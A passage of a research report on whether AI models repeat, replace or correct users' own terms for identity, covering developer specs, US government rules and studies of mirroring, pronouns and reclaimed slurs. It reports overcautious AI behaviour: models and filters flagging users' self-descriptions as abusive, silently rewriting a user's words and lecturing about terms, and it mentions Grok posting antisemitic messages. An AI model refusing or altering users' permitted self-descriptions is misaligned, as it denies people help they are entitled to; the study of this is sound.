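Other developers have published instructions that discourage models from correcting people. Meta's suggested system prompt for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, included instructions never to lecture people "to be nicer or more inclusive" and to write in whatever voice or perspective a user requested. A model that followed this prompt would not tell a user to stop calling himself an addict, but the prompt does not forbid it from silently changing "addict" to "person with an addiction" in his draft.

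xAI began publishing the system prompts of its Grok assistant in May 2025. That July, one version told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and the company removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The instruction was about claims and not about terms, but the episode is a reason to write narrow rules. A developer that wants its model to accept users' own words can say so directly, without telling it to worry less about giving offence.

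Google's advice to prefer person-first wording is for people who write technical documentation, so it is not evidence of how the company instructs its Gemini models. Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Government rules

Governments have long regulated the words in their own documents. In 2010 the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws, and in 2016 it removed "Oriental" and "Negro" from two older statutes. Such laws govern official texts and don't restrict what people say in conversation. Official terms still affect what a model should write, because people encounter them on forms. The federal standard for data on race and ethnicity uses "American Indian or Alaska Native", so a user who calls herself Native American may need a model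 to tell her which box to tick.

The US government rule that deals most directly with language models is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the main example of a prohibited ideology. Its definition of that term refers to race and sex and lists "transgenderism" among the suspect concepts, but does not mention disability or illness.

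The exception for judgments that a user prompts matters for self-descriptions. If a federal employee writes "I'm a trans woman" and asks for help with an email about herself, a model that repeats the phrase is following her prompt. Terms that a developer sets as defaults are easier to challenge. An official could argue that training a model to write "Latinx" for every Hispanic person builds in an ideological judgment, and could make the same argument about training it never to use the word.

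The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies heavily on disclosure by vendors, who must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report outputs that breach the two principles. Neither the order nor the guidance lists approved words for groups of people. The order is enforced through contracts, which must let an agency end the purchase and charge the vendor for the cost of removing a model that does not comply.

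Supporters argue that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to a political aim. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Viking warriors, and a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's approved answer to whether misgendering would be acceptable in that case is "Yes". Supporters can also point out that the order leaves companies free to sell other models to the public.

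Critics, including Senator Edward Markey, object that the government is using its purchasing power to push companies towards its own political views. The order's definition supports part of this complaint, because the government takes a position in a dispute about identity when it names "transgenderism" as an example of dogma. The vagueness of "ideological" is also a problem, because a company may not know which default terms an official will dislike. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the company may avoid the risk by changing its default terms for everyone, which would extend the order's influence well beyond federal contracts.

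Another order, from January 2025, requires federal agencies to use "sex" and not "gender" in the policies and documents it covers. An agency that put this in its assistant's system prompt could restrict the assistant's wording in official text, whatever the user preferred. By contrast, New York City's human rights commission treats an employer's or business's deliberate refusal to use a transgender person's chosen name and pronouns as a possible form of discrimination. The commission wrote this for human staff, and it is unclear how it would apply to a business whose chatbot kept using the wrong pronoun.

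### "I'm an alcoholic": one request under two documents

Suppose a user writes, "I'm an alcoholic. Write me a five-minute talk to give at a meeting on Thursday." OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution both lead to an opening like "My name is Dana and I'm an alcoholic". OpenAI wants the model to follow the user's style preferences, and Anthropic wants it to interpret the request without making unwanted changes to content. Neither company gives the model a reason to write "I'm a person with alcohol use disorder", which would sound strange at most Alcoholics Anonymous meetings.

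OpenAI and Anthropic also agree about claims that the user wants in her talk, such as "I have a disease and I'll have it until I die", which some specialists would dispute. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view on it. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so they don't cover a speech in someone else's voice. If the user asks the model whether alcoholism is always lifelong, both companies want an answer based on evidence.

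The documents differ a little on how to handle the word "meeting". She probably means a recovery meeting, but she could mean a staff meeting where she has decided to tell her colleagues. OpenAI's 2025 version discourages trivial questions and recommends making a safe guess and stating the assumption. Anthropic tells Claude to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. A model trained on OpenAI's text might write the recovery talk and offer to adapt it for work, while Claude might ask before writing. KIberblick reports that under OpenAI's October 2026 version, models should state their assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, which narrows the gap.

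The difference is larger when an operator has its own rule. For example, a clinic that runs the assistant might write in its system prompt, "Never use the word alcoholic. Say person with alcohol use disorder."

| Decision | Under OpenAI's Spec | Under Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clinic's rule apply to the assistant's own remarks? | Yes, because an operator's instruction outranks a user's | Yes, because the clinic plausibly has a legitimate reason |
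| Does it apply to the user's talk? | On its literal wording, yes; on its likely purpose, perhaps not | Also a matter of judgment, with weight given to her right to decide about her own life |
| Should the model tell her about a restriction? | Normally yes, in general terms | It should tell her what it can't help with |

The rule's literal wording covers the talk. But both companies tell their models to consider an instruction's purpose, and the clinic probably wrote this one to stop its assistant from labelling patients, rather than to change what patients say about themselves at a meeting elsewhere. A model could reasonably write "I'm an alcoholic" in the talk and avoid the word in its own comments.

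If the clinic made clear that the rule also covered drafts, a model under either document would generally follow it. OpenAI's 2025 version gives an example in which an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles before giving kilometres, because switching without comment would mislead the user. By the same reasoning, the model should tell Dana that it can't use "alcoholic" here, so that she can put the word back herself before Thursday.

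The two documents differ most when the operator's rule is insulting. Suppose a "tough love" service tells its assistant to call every client a drunk, including clients who object. Anthropic tells Claude to ignore operators' instructions to demean users in ways they would not want, so Claude should refuse. OpenAI's 2025 version lets operators override its default rule against abuse with an explicit instruction. A model following that version would need another reason to refuse, such as the root-level rule against demeaning people for a disability, but it is debatable whether addiction counts as a disability under that rule.

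## Tests of whether models repeat, replace or correct a user's terms

OpenAI and Anthropic leave most choices between contested terms to the model's judgment, so readers can't tell from the companies' documents which word a model will use for the woman with the transport letter. Researchers have tested which words chatbots use for several conditions, but mostly with questions about people other than the user.

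### ChatGPT in 2023

In an early test in 2023, Hackl examined whether the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, repeats a user's phrase or replaces it with a person-first one. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reviews the study. Hackl chose phrases that British health service guidance and similar lists advise against, such as "diabetic patients" and "mental patients", and put each into 7 to 10 short questions. Some were medical ("Should mental patients be given antidepressants?") and some were general ("Do mental patients need a special diet?"). Each question went into a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

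Hackl counted how often the answers used the original phrase and how often they used a person-first substitute, and combined the counts in a Person-First Index:

index = 100 × person-first substitutes ÷ (person-first substitutes + original phrases)

Answers that used "patients with schizophrenia" three times and "schizophrenic patients" once would score 75. Kang and colleagues' scale for books ran the other way, with a high number meaning identity-first wording.

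The index was close to 100 for psychiatric conditions and intellectual disability but about 30 for addiction and obesity, where ChatGPT mostly kept phrases such as "obese people". The noun also affected the answers. ChatGPT almost always used person-first language when asked about "epileptic people", but the index for "epileptic patients" was below 60. Hackl suggests that ChatGPT may have learned different usage from medical and everyday writing.

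Cancer is the most useful case because Hackl tried both forms. The index was 0 when the questions used "cancer patients" and 100 when they used "patients with cancer", so ChatGPT was mirroring the question. If Hackl had tried only the first form, the 0 would have looked like a fixed preference for "cancer patients". The 30 for addiction is similarly ambiguous because it could reflect a weak default or partial mirroring. Only a second set of questions about "people with addiction" could distinguish the two.

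ChatGPT also corrected some phrases without being asked. In many answers, it remarked that "retarded" is offensive, for example, or that "mental patients" is outdated. When Hackl asked it to correct the English in a text, it changed "mental patients" to "patients with mental illnesses" and explained that the new phrase was more sensitive. This matters most when the text is the user's own. ChatGPT also objected to "mad", which some people in the Mad Pride movement proudly call themselves.

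Hackl counted a high index as a success, which makes sense for a student nurse learning to write about patients. For a user who has just called herself autistic, a high index would mean that the model kept replacing her word. The numbers are of limited use now, since they come from one account, a few questions per phrase and a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. But they show that a single model can repeat one term, replace another and lecture the user about a third.

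### Addiction and the scoring of "addict"

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a larger test by Wang and colleagues at the hospital group. They gave 14 models 60 prompts about alcohol use disorder, alcohol-related liver disease and substance use disorder, and physicians checked the answers for stigmatizing terms. At least one appeared in 35.4% of answers, and in 6.3% when the researchers added instructions about wording. Mass General Brigham calls this an 88% reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds, while the share of answers fell by 82%.

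Walter (2025), in *Unmasking AI Bias*, an article for an addiction information site, adds that the models were the versions available in mid-September 2024 and that the instructions listed forbidden terms and preferred alternatives. Questions about liver disease were more than twice as likely as those about alcohol use disorder to produce a stigmatizing term, perhaps because "alcoholic cirrhosis" was long the ordinary name of a disease. Longer answers were also more likely to contain such a term, since they gave a model more chances to use one.

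The scoring followed guidance from the two US institutes on drug abuse and alcoholism. The published list of terms marks "addict" as an error, to be replaced with "person with substance use disorder", and makes no exception for people who call themselves addicts. The scoring was therefore stricter than the drug abuse institute's advice, which is to use the terms people choose for themselves. If a model had written "My name is Dana and I'm an alcoholic" for Dana to say at a recovery meeting, the physicians would presumably have had to mark it as stigmatizing.

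According to de Vries and Schaub, the models used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the user's own prompt contained those words. Some of the errors in the 35.4% were therefore cases of mirroring, and training a model to do better on this test would also train it to mirror less. That would be an improvement when a nurse asks for a leaflet about "addicts", but a loss for many users who call themselves alcoholics. *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems* similarly argues that the language of "alcoholism" can do harm through public stigma in some contexts and help recovery in others.

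There is a good argument for the strict rule when other people will read the text. De Vries and Schaub describe an experiment by Mittal and colleagues in which AI-generated text with stigmatizing language made readers more punitive towards people with opioid use disorder, while destigmatizing text made them more compassionate. A clinic could keep that benefit and still exempt users' descriptions of themselves by adding a clause to its instructions. Wang and colleagues' results don't show how well models would follow such a clause.

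Cleveland Clinic's *When More Isn't Better* reports on a study of ChatGPT's educational material about opioid use disorder. The study found no significant increase in stigmatizing terms, though the text was hard to read. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who counted any stigmatizing term, because an "increase" depends on what ChatGPT is compared with.

Some researchers have built systems specifically to replace people's terms. *Words Matter* (2024) describes one that uses a language model to rewrite online posts about drug use. It changes "My mom is an addict" to "My mom has a substance use disorder", with no input from the mother on which term she prefers.

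### Three chatbots on autism

Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, put 44 questions that parents often ask about autism to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in May 2025. They asked in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye. They used private browsing and, where they could, new accounts, so that the chatbots would have as little information as possible about who was asking. Four researchers classed each answer as mainly medical in its language, mainly neurodiversity-affirming (treating autism as a difference and not a defect), or mixed.

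| Share of answers in mainly medical language | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 61% | 71% | 68% |
| England, English | 57% | 68% | 71% |
| Türkiye, English | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 71% | 66% | 77% |

Almost all the other answers were mixed, and at most 2% of any chatbot's answers in any setting were mainly affirming. Each percentage comes from 44 answers, so the differences between settings amount to only a few answers. ChatGPT's rise from 64% in English to 71% in Turkish, for example, is about three answers. Rakap and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. The table is therefore weak evidence that country or language matters, but fairly strong evidence that medical language dominated everywhere.

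The categories also cover more than the choice between "autistic person" and "person with autism". An answer could say "autistic children" throughout and still be classed as medical if it listed their deficits and recommended treatments. The results therefore can't show which form a chatbot would use for the woman with the transport letter. They suggest that changing a model's default from "with autism" to "autistic" would leave much of what some autistic users object to unchanged, because the surrounding sentences would still describe autism as an illness.

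### How strongly a user's words affect the reply

Linguists who study convergence have measured mirroring on a much larger scale, though for ordinary words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used real ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, with up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each word, Blevins calculated a convergence score:

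convergence = share of replies with the word when the previous message had it − share of all replies with the word

If ChatGPT used "physician" in 5% of all its replies but in 45% of its replies to messages containing "physician", its score for that word would be 0.40. Blevins calculated this score for 100 common nouns in each language. For languages with a suitable dictionary, Blevins chose nouns with at least one synonym, so that the speaker could have used another word.

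In English, ChatGPT scored an average of 0.442 for taking up its users' nouns, about three times the users' score of 0.141 for taking up ChatGPT's. People talking to other people scored between 0.103 and 0.132. The imbalance between ChatGPT and its users appeared in all eight languages. It also appeared, but more weakly, for small words such as pronouns and articles.

These scores probably overstate how often ChatGPT chose the user's word over a synonym. If someone asks how to sell a car, nearly any useful answer will contain "car", especially if it's long. Subtracting the word's overall frequency doesn't correct for the topic. A better measure for contested terms would be how often each label appears among replies that refer to the group in some way.

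Blevins found that some scores rose from turn to turn and others fell, with no pattern across languages. So if a model ignores a user's word "autistic" in its first reply, the user has little reason to expect it to adopt the word later in the conversation.

Training models to follow requests seems to reduce convergence, with one exception. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. They gave 16 Gemma and Llama models the opening turns of human conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had them write one speaker's later turns to compare with what that speaker had actually said.

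The models generally reused more of the other speaker's words than the human had. The instruction-tuned versions converged less than the base models on most measures, but they repeated more proper nouns, such as names. That exception has little bearing on contested terms like "autistic" and "diabetic", which are not proper nouns.

Blevins and colleagues also found that the models' turns tended to resemble the earlier turns of the speaker whose part they were playing. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) studies a related tendency, that of models to adapt their sentence structures to a partner's. If both tendencies carry over to chatbots, then when a user writes "autistic" and the model has already written "with autism", both wordings would influence the model's next reply. A correction from the user would have to overcome the model's own earlier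 wording as well as its default.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked at the probabilities behind this behaviour. Entrainment here means that a model becomes more likely to produce some text because the text has appeared in its prompt. They tested 26 models with prompts such as "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" and calculated how probable the irrelevant first sentence was as an answer, with and without that sentence in the prompt:

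entrainment = average log-probability per token with the sentence in the prompt − the same average without it

In the three model families where Liu and Chu compared base and instruction-tuned versions, the average was 2.02 on a logarithmic scale. This means that each token (a word or part of a word) in the sentence became about 7.5 times as probable.

Instruction tuning hardly changed this. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 2.11 before tuning and 2.14 after, and in the other two families it fell only slightly. But the extra sentence reduced the tuned models' accuracy less. In the same Llama model, an irrelevant true sentence cut accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% before tuning and from 79.2% to 73.0% after it. Across the three families, tuning reduced the average loss of accuracy by 40% to 70%. Larger models usually showed less entrainment, but even the largest showed a good deal.

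Liu and Chu also traced much of the effect to 2% to 4% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching these heads off roughly halved entrainment and reduced accuracy only slightly. A developer that did this to prevent errors caused by irrelevant text might also unintentionally make its model less likely to repeat a user's own term, such as "autistic".

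As a rough illustration of how a default and this pull could combine, suppose the user's phrase makes a model 7.5 times as likely to choose that phrase over the alternative. Liu and Chu measured whole sentences, so the figure for a single phrase could be quite different.

| Odds of the user's phrase before she writes it | Odds afterwards | Chance that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
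| 1 to 4 | 7.5 to 4 | 65% |
| 1 to 100 | 7.5 to 100 | 7% |

The first row resembles Hackl's result for "cancer patients" and the last resembles the result for "schizophrenic patients". On this account, without needing a rule about which terms to mirror, a model mirrors the user's phrase where its training left the choice open and replaces the phrase where training strongly discouraged it. If so, models trained on style guides will be least likely to mirror users whose terms those guides most discourage, such as "alcoholic".

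### Pronouns after someone has stated them

Tests of pronouns come closer to the problem, because the prompt states which word is right. In the original MISGENDERED benchmark, a prompt might say that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr and then ask the model to fill a gap in a sentence about Aamari. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older models in that study chose correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe". Accuracy on neopronouns rose to between 45% and 65% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so the models could often produce the right forms but needed more than a statement of the person's pronouns.

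Tang and colleagues tested five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. They found clear improvement, especially for "he", "she" and "they", but inconsistent results for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports similar results. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 used the stated pronoun more often than older models did and left pronouns out less often, but they still sometimes replaced the stated pronoun with another. Most models did best with "he" and "she", followed by "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey", and then rarer forms such as "thon".

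Tang and colleagues also added a reverse task, in which the model infers gender from pronouns. It reads "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must say whether Alex is male, female or non-binary, with non-binary as the correct answer. Rewarding this answer is doubtful, because people's pronouns don't always reveal their gender, and a model that does well has learned to assign an identity that nobody in the text has claimed. With a real user, it would be better to use "xe" without inferring a gender.

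A fill-in-the-gap test can also miss how a model uses pronouns in longer text. In *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), people sorted 2,400 model-written passages into three groups: those with the right pronoun throughout, those with a wrong pronoun anywhere, and those with no pronoun. A passage that begins with "xe" and switches to "he" in the second sentence counts as misgendering. The third group is useful because a model can avoid mistakes by repeating the name, which is sometimes tactful and sometimes awkward. *ProText* (2026) points out that most existing tests use templates, sentence completions or multiple-choice questions, and offers a set of longer texts instead.

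*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) evaluates summaries of conversations between several people. It counts a mistake only if the summary contradicts a gender specified in the conversation. A summary passes if it guesses a gender that nobody has mentioned, even if the guess is wrong.

Nearly all of these tests concern named third parties. This is less of a weakness for pronouns than for other terms, because a chatbot addresses its user as "you" and needs another pronoun mainly when it writes about the user in the third person, as in a bio, a draft reference or a note to a doctor. But "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem" at the start of an exercise is more formal than "I use they/them, by the way" in the middle of a request, and a model that follows the first may overlook the second.

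### First-person tests in 2026

Only a few recent experiments have users describe themselves. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) comes closest to this report's topic. It added one sentence, such as "I'm gay", "I'm disabled" or "I'm an immigrant", to the start of posts by people in distress. The added sentences covered nine marginalised identities, four majority identities for comparison, and two neutral disclosures ("student" and "teacher"). One version of each post had no disclosure. Since the rest of the post stayed the same, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the added sentence.

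The experiment varies the user's identity but not the term she uses for it. No version changes "I'm gay" to "I'm homosexual", or "I'm disabled" to "I'm a person with a disability", so the experiment cannot show whether models repeat one term and replace the other. Adding a few such versions of the opening sentence would make it possible to test this.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares models' answers to mental health questions that state no identity, a straight identity or an LGBTQIA+ identity. The answers often acknowledged the LGBTQIA+ identity, and in nine cases they brought it in more than the question required. No answer did this for users who said they were straight. In one further case, a user who had mentioned no sexual identity asked about hearing voices and taking medication, but the model assumed one and answered about that instead. These results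 suggest that tests of mirroring should also check for overuse, because a model that tiresomely repeated "as a gay man" in every paragraph would still get a perfect score for using the user's word.

Two other studies deal with autism. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) compares "autistic person" with "person with autism" in the role assigned to the model, not in users' messages. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic people compared a model's answers with and without an autism disclosure, mainly to see how the advice changed.

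None of these studies varies the term a user chooses for the same identity and counts which term the model then uses. No published test seems to cover what happens after a user corrects a model's term. The tests that do count terms used GPT-3.5 and models from 2024 and 2025, which are all several generations older than the models people use now. The woman's question about her letter therefore has no direct experimental answer for any current model.

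### The missing experiment

The experiment would be easy to set up. Researchers would write several hundred ordinary requests that involve autism, such as help with a transport application or advice on a noisy office. They would then make three versions of each, opening with "I'm autistic", "I'm a person with autism" or "I have an autism diagnosis". The third version would show which term the model uses by default, as far as any sentence about autism can. For remarks about the group, the results should let researchers distinguish habits that look alike in a simpler test.

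| How the model behaves | Identity-first after "I'm autistic" | Identity-first after "I'm a person with autism" | Identity-first after "I have an autism diagnosis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the user | 100% | 0% | Depends on its default |
| Always uses person-first wording | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always uses identity-first wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test that used only "I'm autistic" could not distinguish the first row from the last. Real models would fall in between, and the difference between the first two columns would measure how much they mirror the user's wording. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 answers to each version, far more than Hackl's 7 to 10 questions per phrase. The answers should come from many different requests, because repeated answers to one request tend to be alike.

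A further version, "My brother is autistic", would show whether results from questions about other people carry over to users who describe themselves. If models treated the two alike, the older studies would be much more useful. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with other terms, including "diabetic", "alcoholic", "transsexual" and "Latinx", since Hackl's results differed so much between words. Reclaimed slurs would need a separate test because safety training may lead a model to refuse them altogether.

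For each request, the model should produce other texts besides a chat reply, such as a letter in the user's voice, a third-person bio and a grammar-corrected version of a paragraph in which she has already used her term. Readers would record whether each text repeats the term, replaces it, comments on it or leaves out any label. They should report omissions separately. Otherwise, a model that drops the label whenever a user writes "alcoholic" could appear to repeat users' terms perfectly, because only its few remaining answers would be counted.

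Experiments on human conversation could be adapted to test whether a model keeps following a user's correction. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which a partner calls a picture either a "bus" or a "coach", and the researchers record how often the participant later uses the partner's word. In a chatbot version, the user could write "Please say autistic, not with autism", make unrelated requests about recipes or spreadsheets, and return to autism after two, ten or thirty messages. The researchers would check whether the model goes back to the old term, and whether it follows the correction in its replies but not in a letter it drafts later.

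Finally, the researchers would have to decide what counts as a mistake. They could score each text twice, once against the user's word and once against a style guide, and publish both results, whereas Wang and colleagues compared every answer with one list. A hospital choosing an assistant to write leaflets could look at the style guide score, and a company whose users mostly want help with their own letters could look at the score based on the user's word.

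## Tests of how models judge and rewrite reclaimed and in-group language

When Jo writes "I'm a dyke, write my bio", a model that mistakes her sentence for abuse may refuse, add a warning about offensive language, or replace "dyke" with "lesbian" without telling her. If the developer also runs a separate filter that scores messages for abuse, the filter could block her request before the model answers it.

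Most research on this problem comes from social media moderation. Researchers show a model a post and ask whether it is harmful, or whether the writer has reclaimed the slur in it. A model that can't tell a self-description from an insult is more likely to mishandle both these posts and requests like Jo's. But labelling a post and helping with a request are different tasks, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model would refuse to write Jo's bio.

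### Telling older models who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues built their test from tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an automatic toxicity filter, had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight words, including "queer", "dyke" and "tranny". Two of six trans and non-binary annotators judged each sentence twice, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the writer did not.

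The annotators considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author was an insider and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. Part of this gap comes from their instructions, under which most kinds of harm, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted only if an outsider was responsible. An insider's post was harmful only if it made someone fear injury or defended an oppressive system.

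The researchers then tested Detoxify, Google's Perspective API (another filter) and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Without information about the writer, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the sentences that were harmful when written by an insider, but only 18% of the sentences it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every sentence, about 16% would have been harmful.

Telling the models that an insider had written the post helped GPT-3.5 a little and Llama 2 not at all. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the share of flagged sentences that were harmful to 31% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for Llama 2. Mistral reached 32% but missed nearly three quarters of the harmful sentences.

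The choice of slur also affected the models' scores much more than the annotators' scores. When the prompt gave no information about the writer, it explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators. The effect on the models shrank as the prompt gave more context.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on 464 sentences whose wording showed that the writer was an insider, for example by calling the group "us". When the models were given no extra information, only 4% to 8% of the sentences each one flagged in this subset were harmful. But the published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful, so these percentages would have been low even for a much better filter. The share of harmless sentences that each model flagged is a fairer measure. By a rough calculation from the same figures, GPT-3.5 flagged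 about 60% of harmless sentences in this subset and 80% in the full set, while Llama 2 flagged about 45% and 70%. The insider wording therefore seems to have helped the models, but they still flagged far too many harmless sentences.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose tweets that one filter had already misjudged. The language models are also several generations old. A more recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), uses a plain prompt and a second one that tells the model to assume the writer belongs to the community. The second prompt also tells the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics and defines "reclaimed" and "derogatory", so a difference in results could not be attributed to the writer's identity alone.

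### Disagreement among members of one group

Even with information about who is speaking, a model needs a standard for what is acceptable, and members of the group may not share one. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI. Each judged 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) or the b-word (for women). Their judgments included whether the post was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and whether they would want a moderation system to report it.

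The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Annotators agreed most about whether a post was derogatory, but the highest alpha on that question was only 0.33.

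Alpha can make annotators look more divided than they are when nearly all of them give the same answer. If annotators say "report it" 95% of the time, two of them would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so 92% actual agreement gives an alpha of only about 0.16. This may be why alpha was −0.06 for whether to report an outsider's use of the n-word, because many annotators could have said yes to almost every post.

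Annotators also disagreed about what some posts meant. One took a tweet about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought the tweet was nonsense. Some of the f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog.

The sample is very small, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of annotators per word. One passage lists six for the f-word and nine for the b-word, while another lists the reverse. Its totals for missing answers are consistent with nine for the b-word. Chance and colleagues don't claim that their annotators represent their communities, and people who work in AI may well judge moderation differently from other users.

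They also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for identity attacks, which runs from 0 to 1. For each post, they took the difference between this score and the share of annotators who would report the post, then averaged the differences, so a smaller average means a closer match.

| Word | Average gap if the writer is an insider | Average gap if the writer is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
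| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Overall, the filter's scores fit the assumption that an outsider wrote the post. But this result comes entirely from the n-word, for which no post scored below 0.40, whatever its context. For the other two words together, the scores fit the assumption of an insider author slightly better. The comparison also treats Perspective's score as a forecast of how many people would report a post, which is debatable.

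A few of Perspective's largest errors were on self-descriptions. Its score for "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if an insider had written it. Words that aren't slurs can also lead to moderation. One annotator said in an interview that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their bio contained the word "trans".

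### A competition in three languages

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in Italian, Spanish and English. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts, had five native speakers label each one, and used the majority label. They tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ+, which meant that many of the people deciding what counted as reclaimed were not LGBTQ+.

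The competition ranked systems by macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the posts a system marks that really belong to the category) with recall (the share of the posts in the category that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed uses and one for all other uses. The best scores below come from the final ranking in Dang, Vo and Dang (2026), *NamDang at MultiPride@EVALITA 2026*, and are for systems given only the post. The baseline is a standard system that the organisers trained for comparison.

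| Language | Posts labelled reclaimed | Annotators' alpha | Baseline macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.60 | 0.873 | 0.898 |
| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.16 | 0.576 | 0.642 |

The English score overstates success at recognising reclaimed uses, which are so rare in the English data that a system that never recognised one would still score about 0.48. Dang and colleagues came third in English with 0.631, but their F1 for reclaimed uses alone was 0.32. Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026), in *I2C At MultiPRIDE*, report that the better of their two systems found 72% of the reclaimed uses in Italian and 21% in English.

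The scores fall in the same order as the annotators' agreement, probably because no system can predict a vote well if a different five people would often have voted differently. One of the English posts that the majority labelled reclaimed is by someone who says they use "tranny" only when working on their cars, as short for "transmission". English also had the fewest reclaimed examples for systems to learn from. Dang and colleagues add that in English the difference between insider and outsider use often depends almost entirely on who is speaking, which a system can't determine from the text alone.

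Most teams adapted fairly small models, so the results are a poor guide to how a current assistant would do. Avahi, the only team that used a proprietary model, got the best English score, but a combination of small models came within 0.01 of it.

In Italian and Spanish, the organisers also let teams use the writer's profile. One team trained a model to estimate, from people's posts and profiles, how likely they were to be LGBTQ+. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity to improve moderation because it supports surveillance. A chatbot has less reason to guess, since a user like Jo has already said the word describes her.

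### Words that autistic people use for themselves

The same problem arises with milder words. Some autistic people call themselves "aspie", from Asperger's syndrome, while others consider the term outdated or offensive. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether sentences from Reddit were ableist (demeaning to disabled people) towards autistic people. The models often labelled "aspie" and "autie" ableist, even when writers were plainly describing themselves.

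The models were much more tolerant of medical language. They kept calling descriptions of autism as a "deficit" or "illness" harmless, even after the researchers gave them 58 examples in which human annotators had marked such descriptions as anti-autistic. Asking a model to answer as someone very accepting of autistic people, or as someone with many autistic traits, didn't help much either. An assistant that judges language this way might warn a user against calling herself an aspie but still describe her autism as a deficit.

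Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the models were matching keywords, while the human annotators considered who was speaking and why. The labels are better evidence for this than the models' explanations, which are weak evidence because the prompt asked for fewer than five words, leaving room for little except a keyword.

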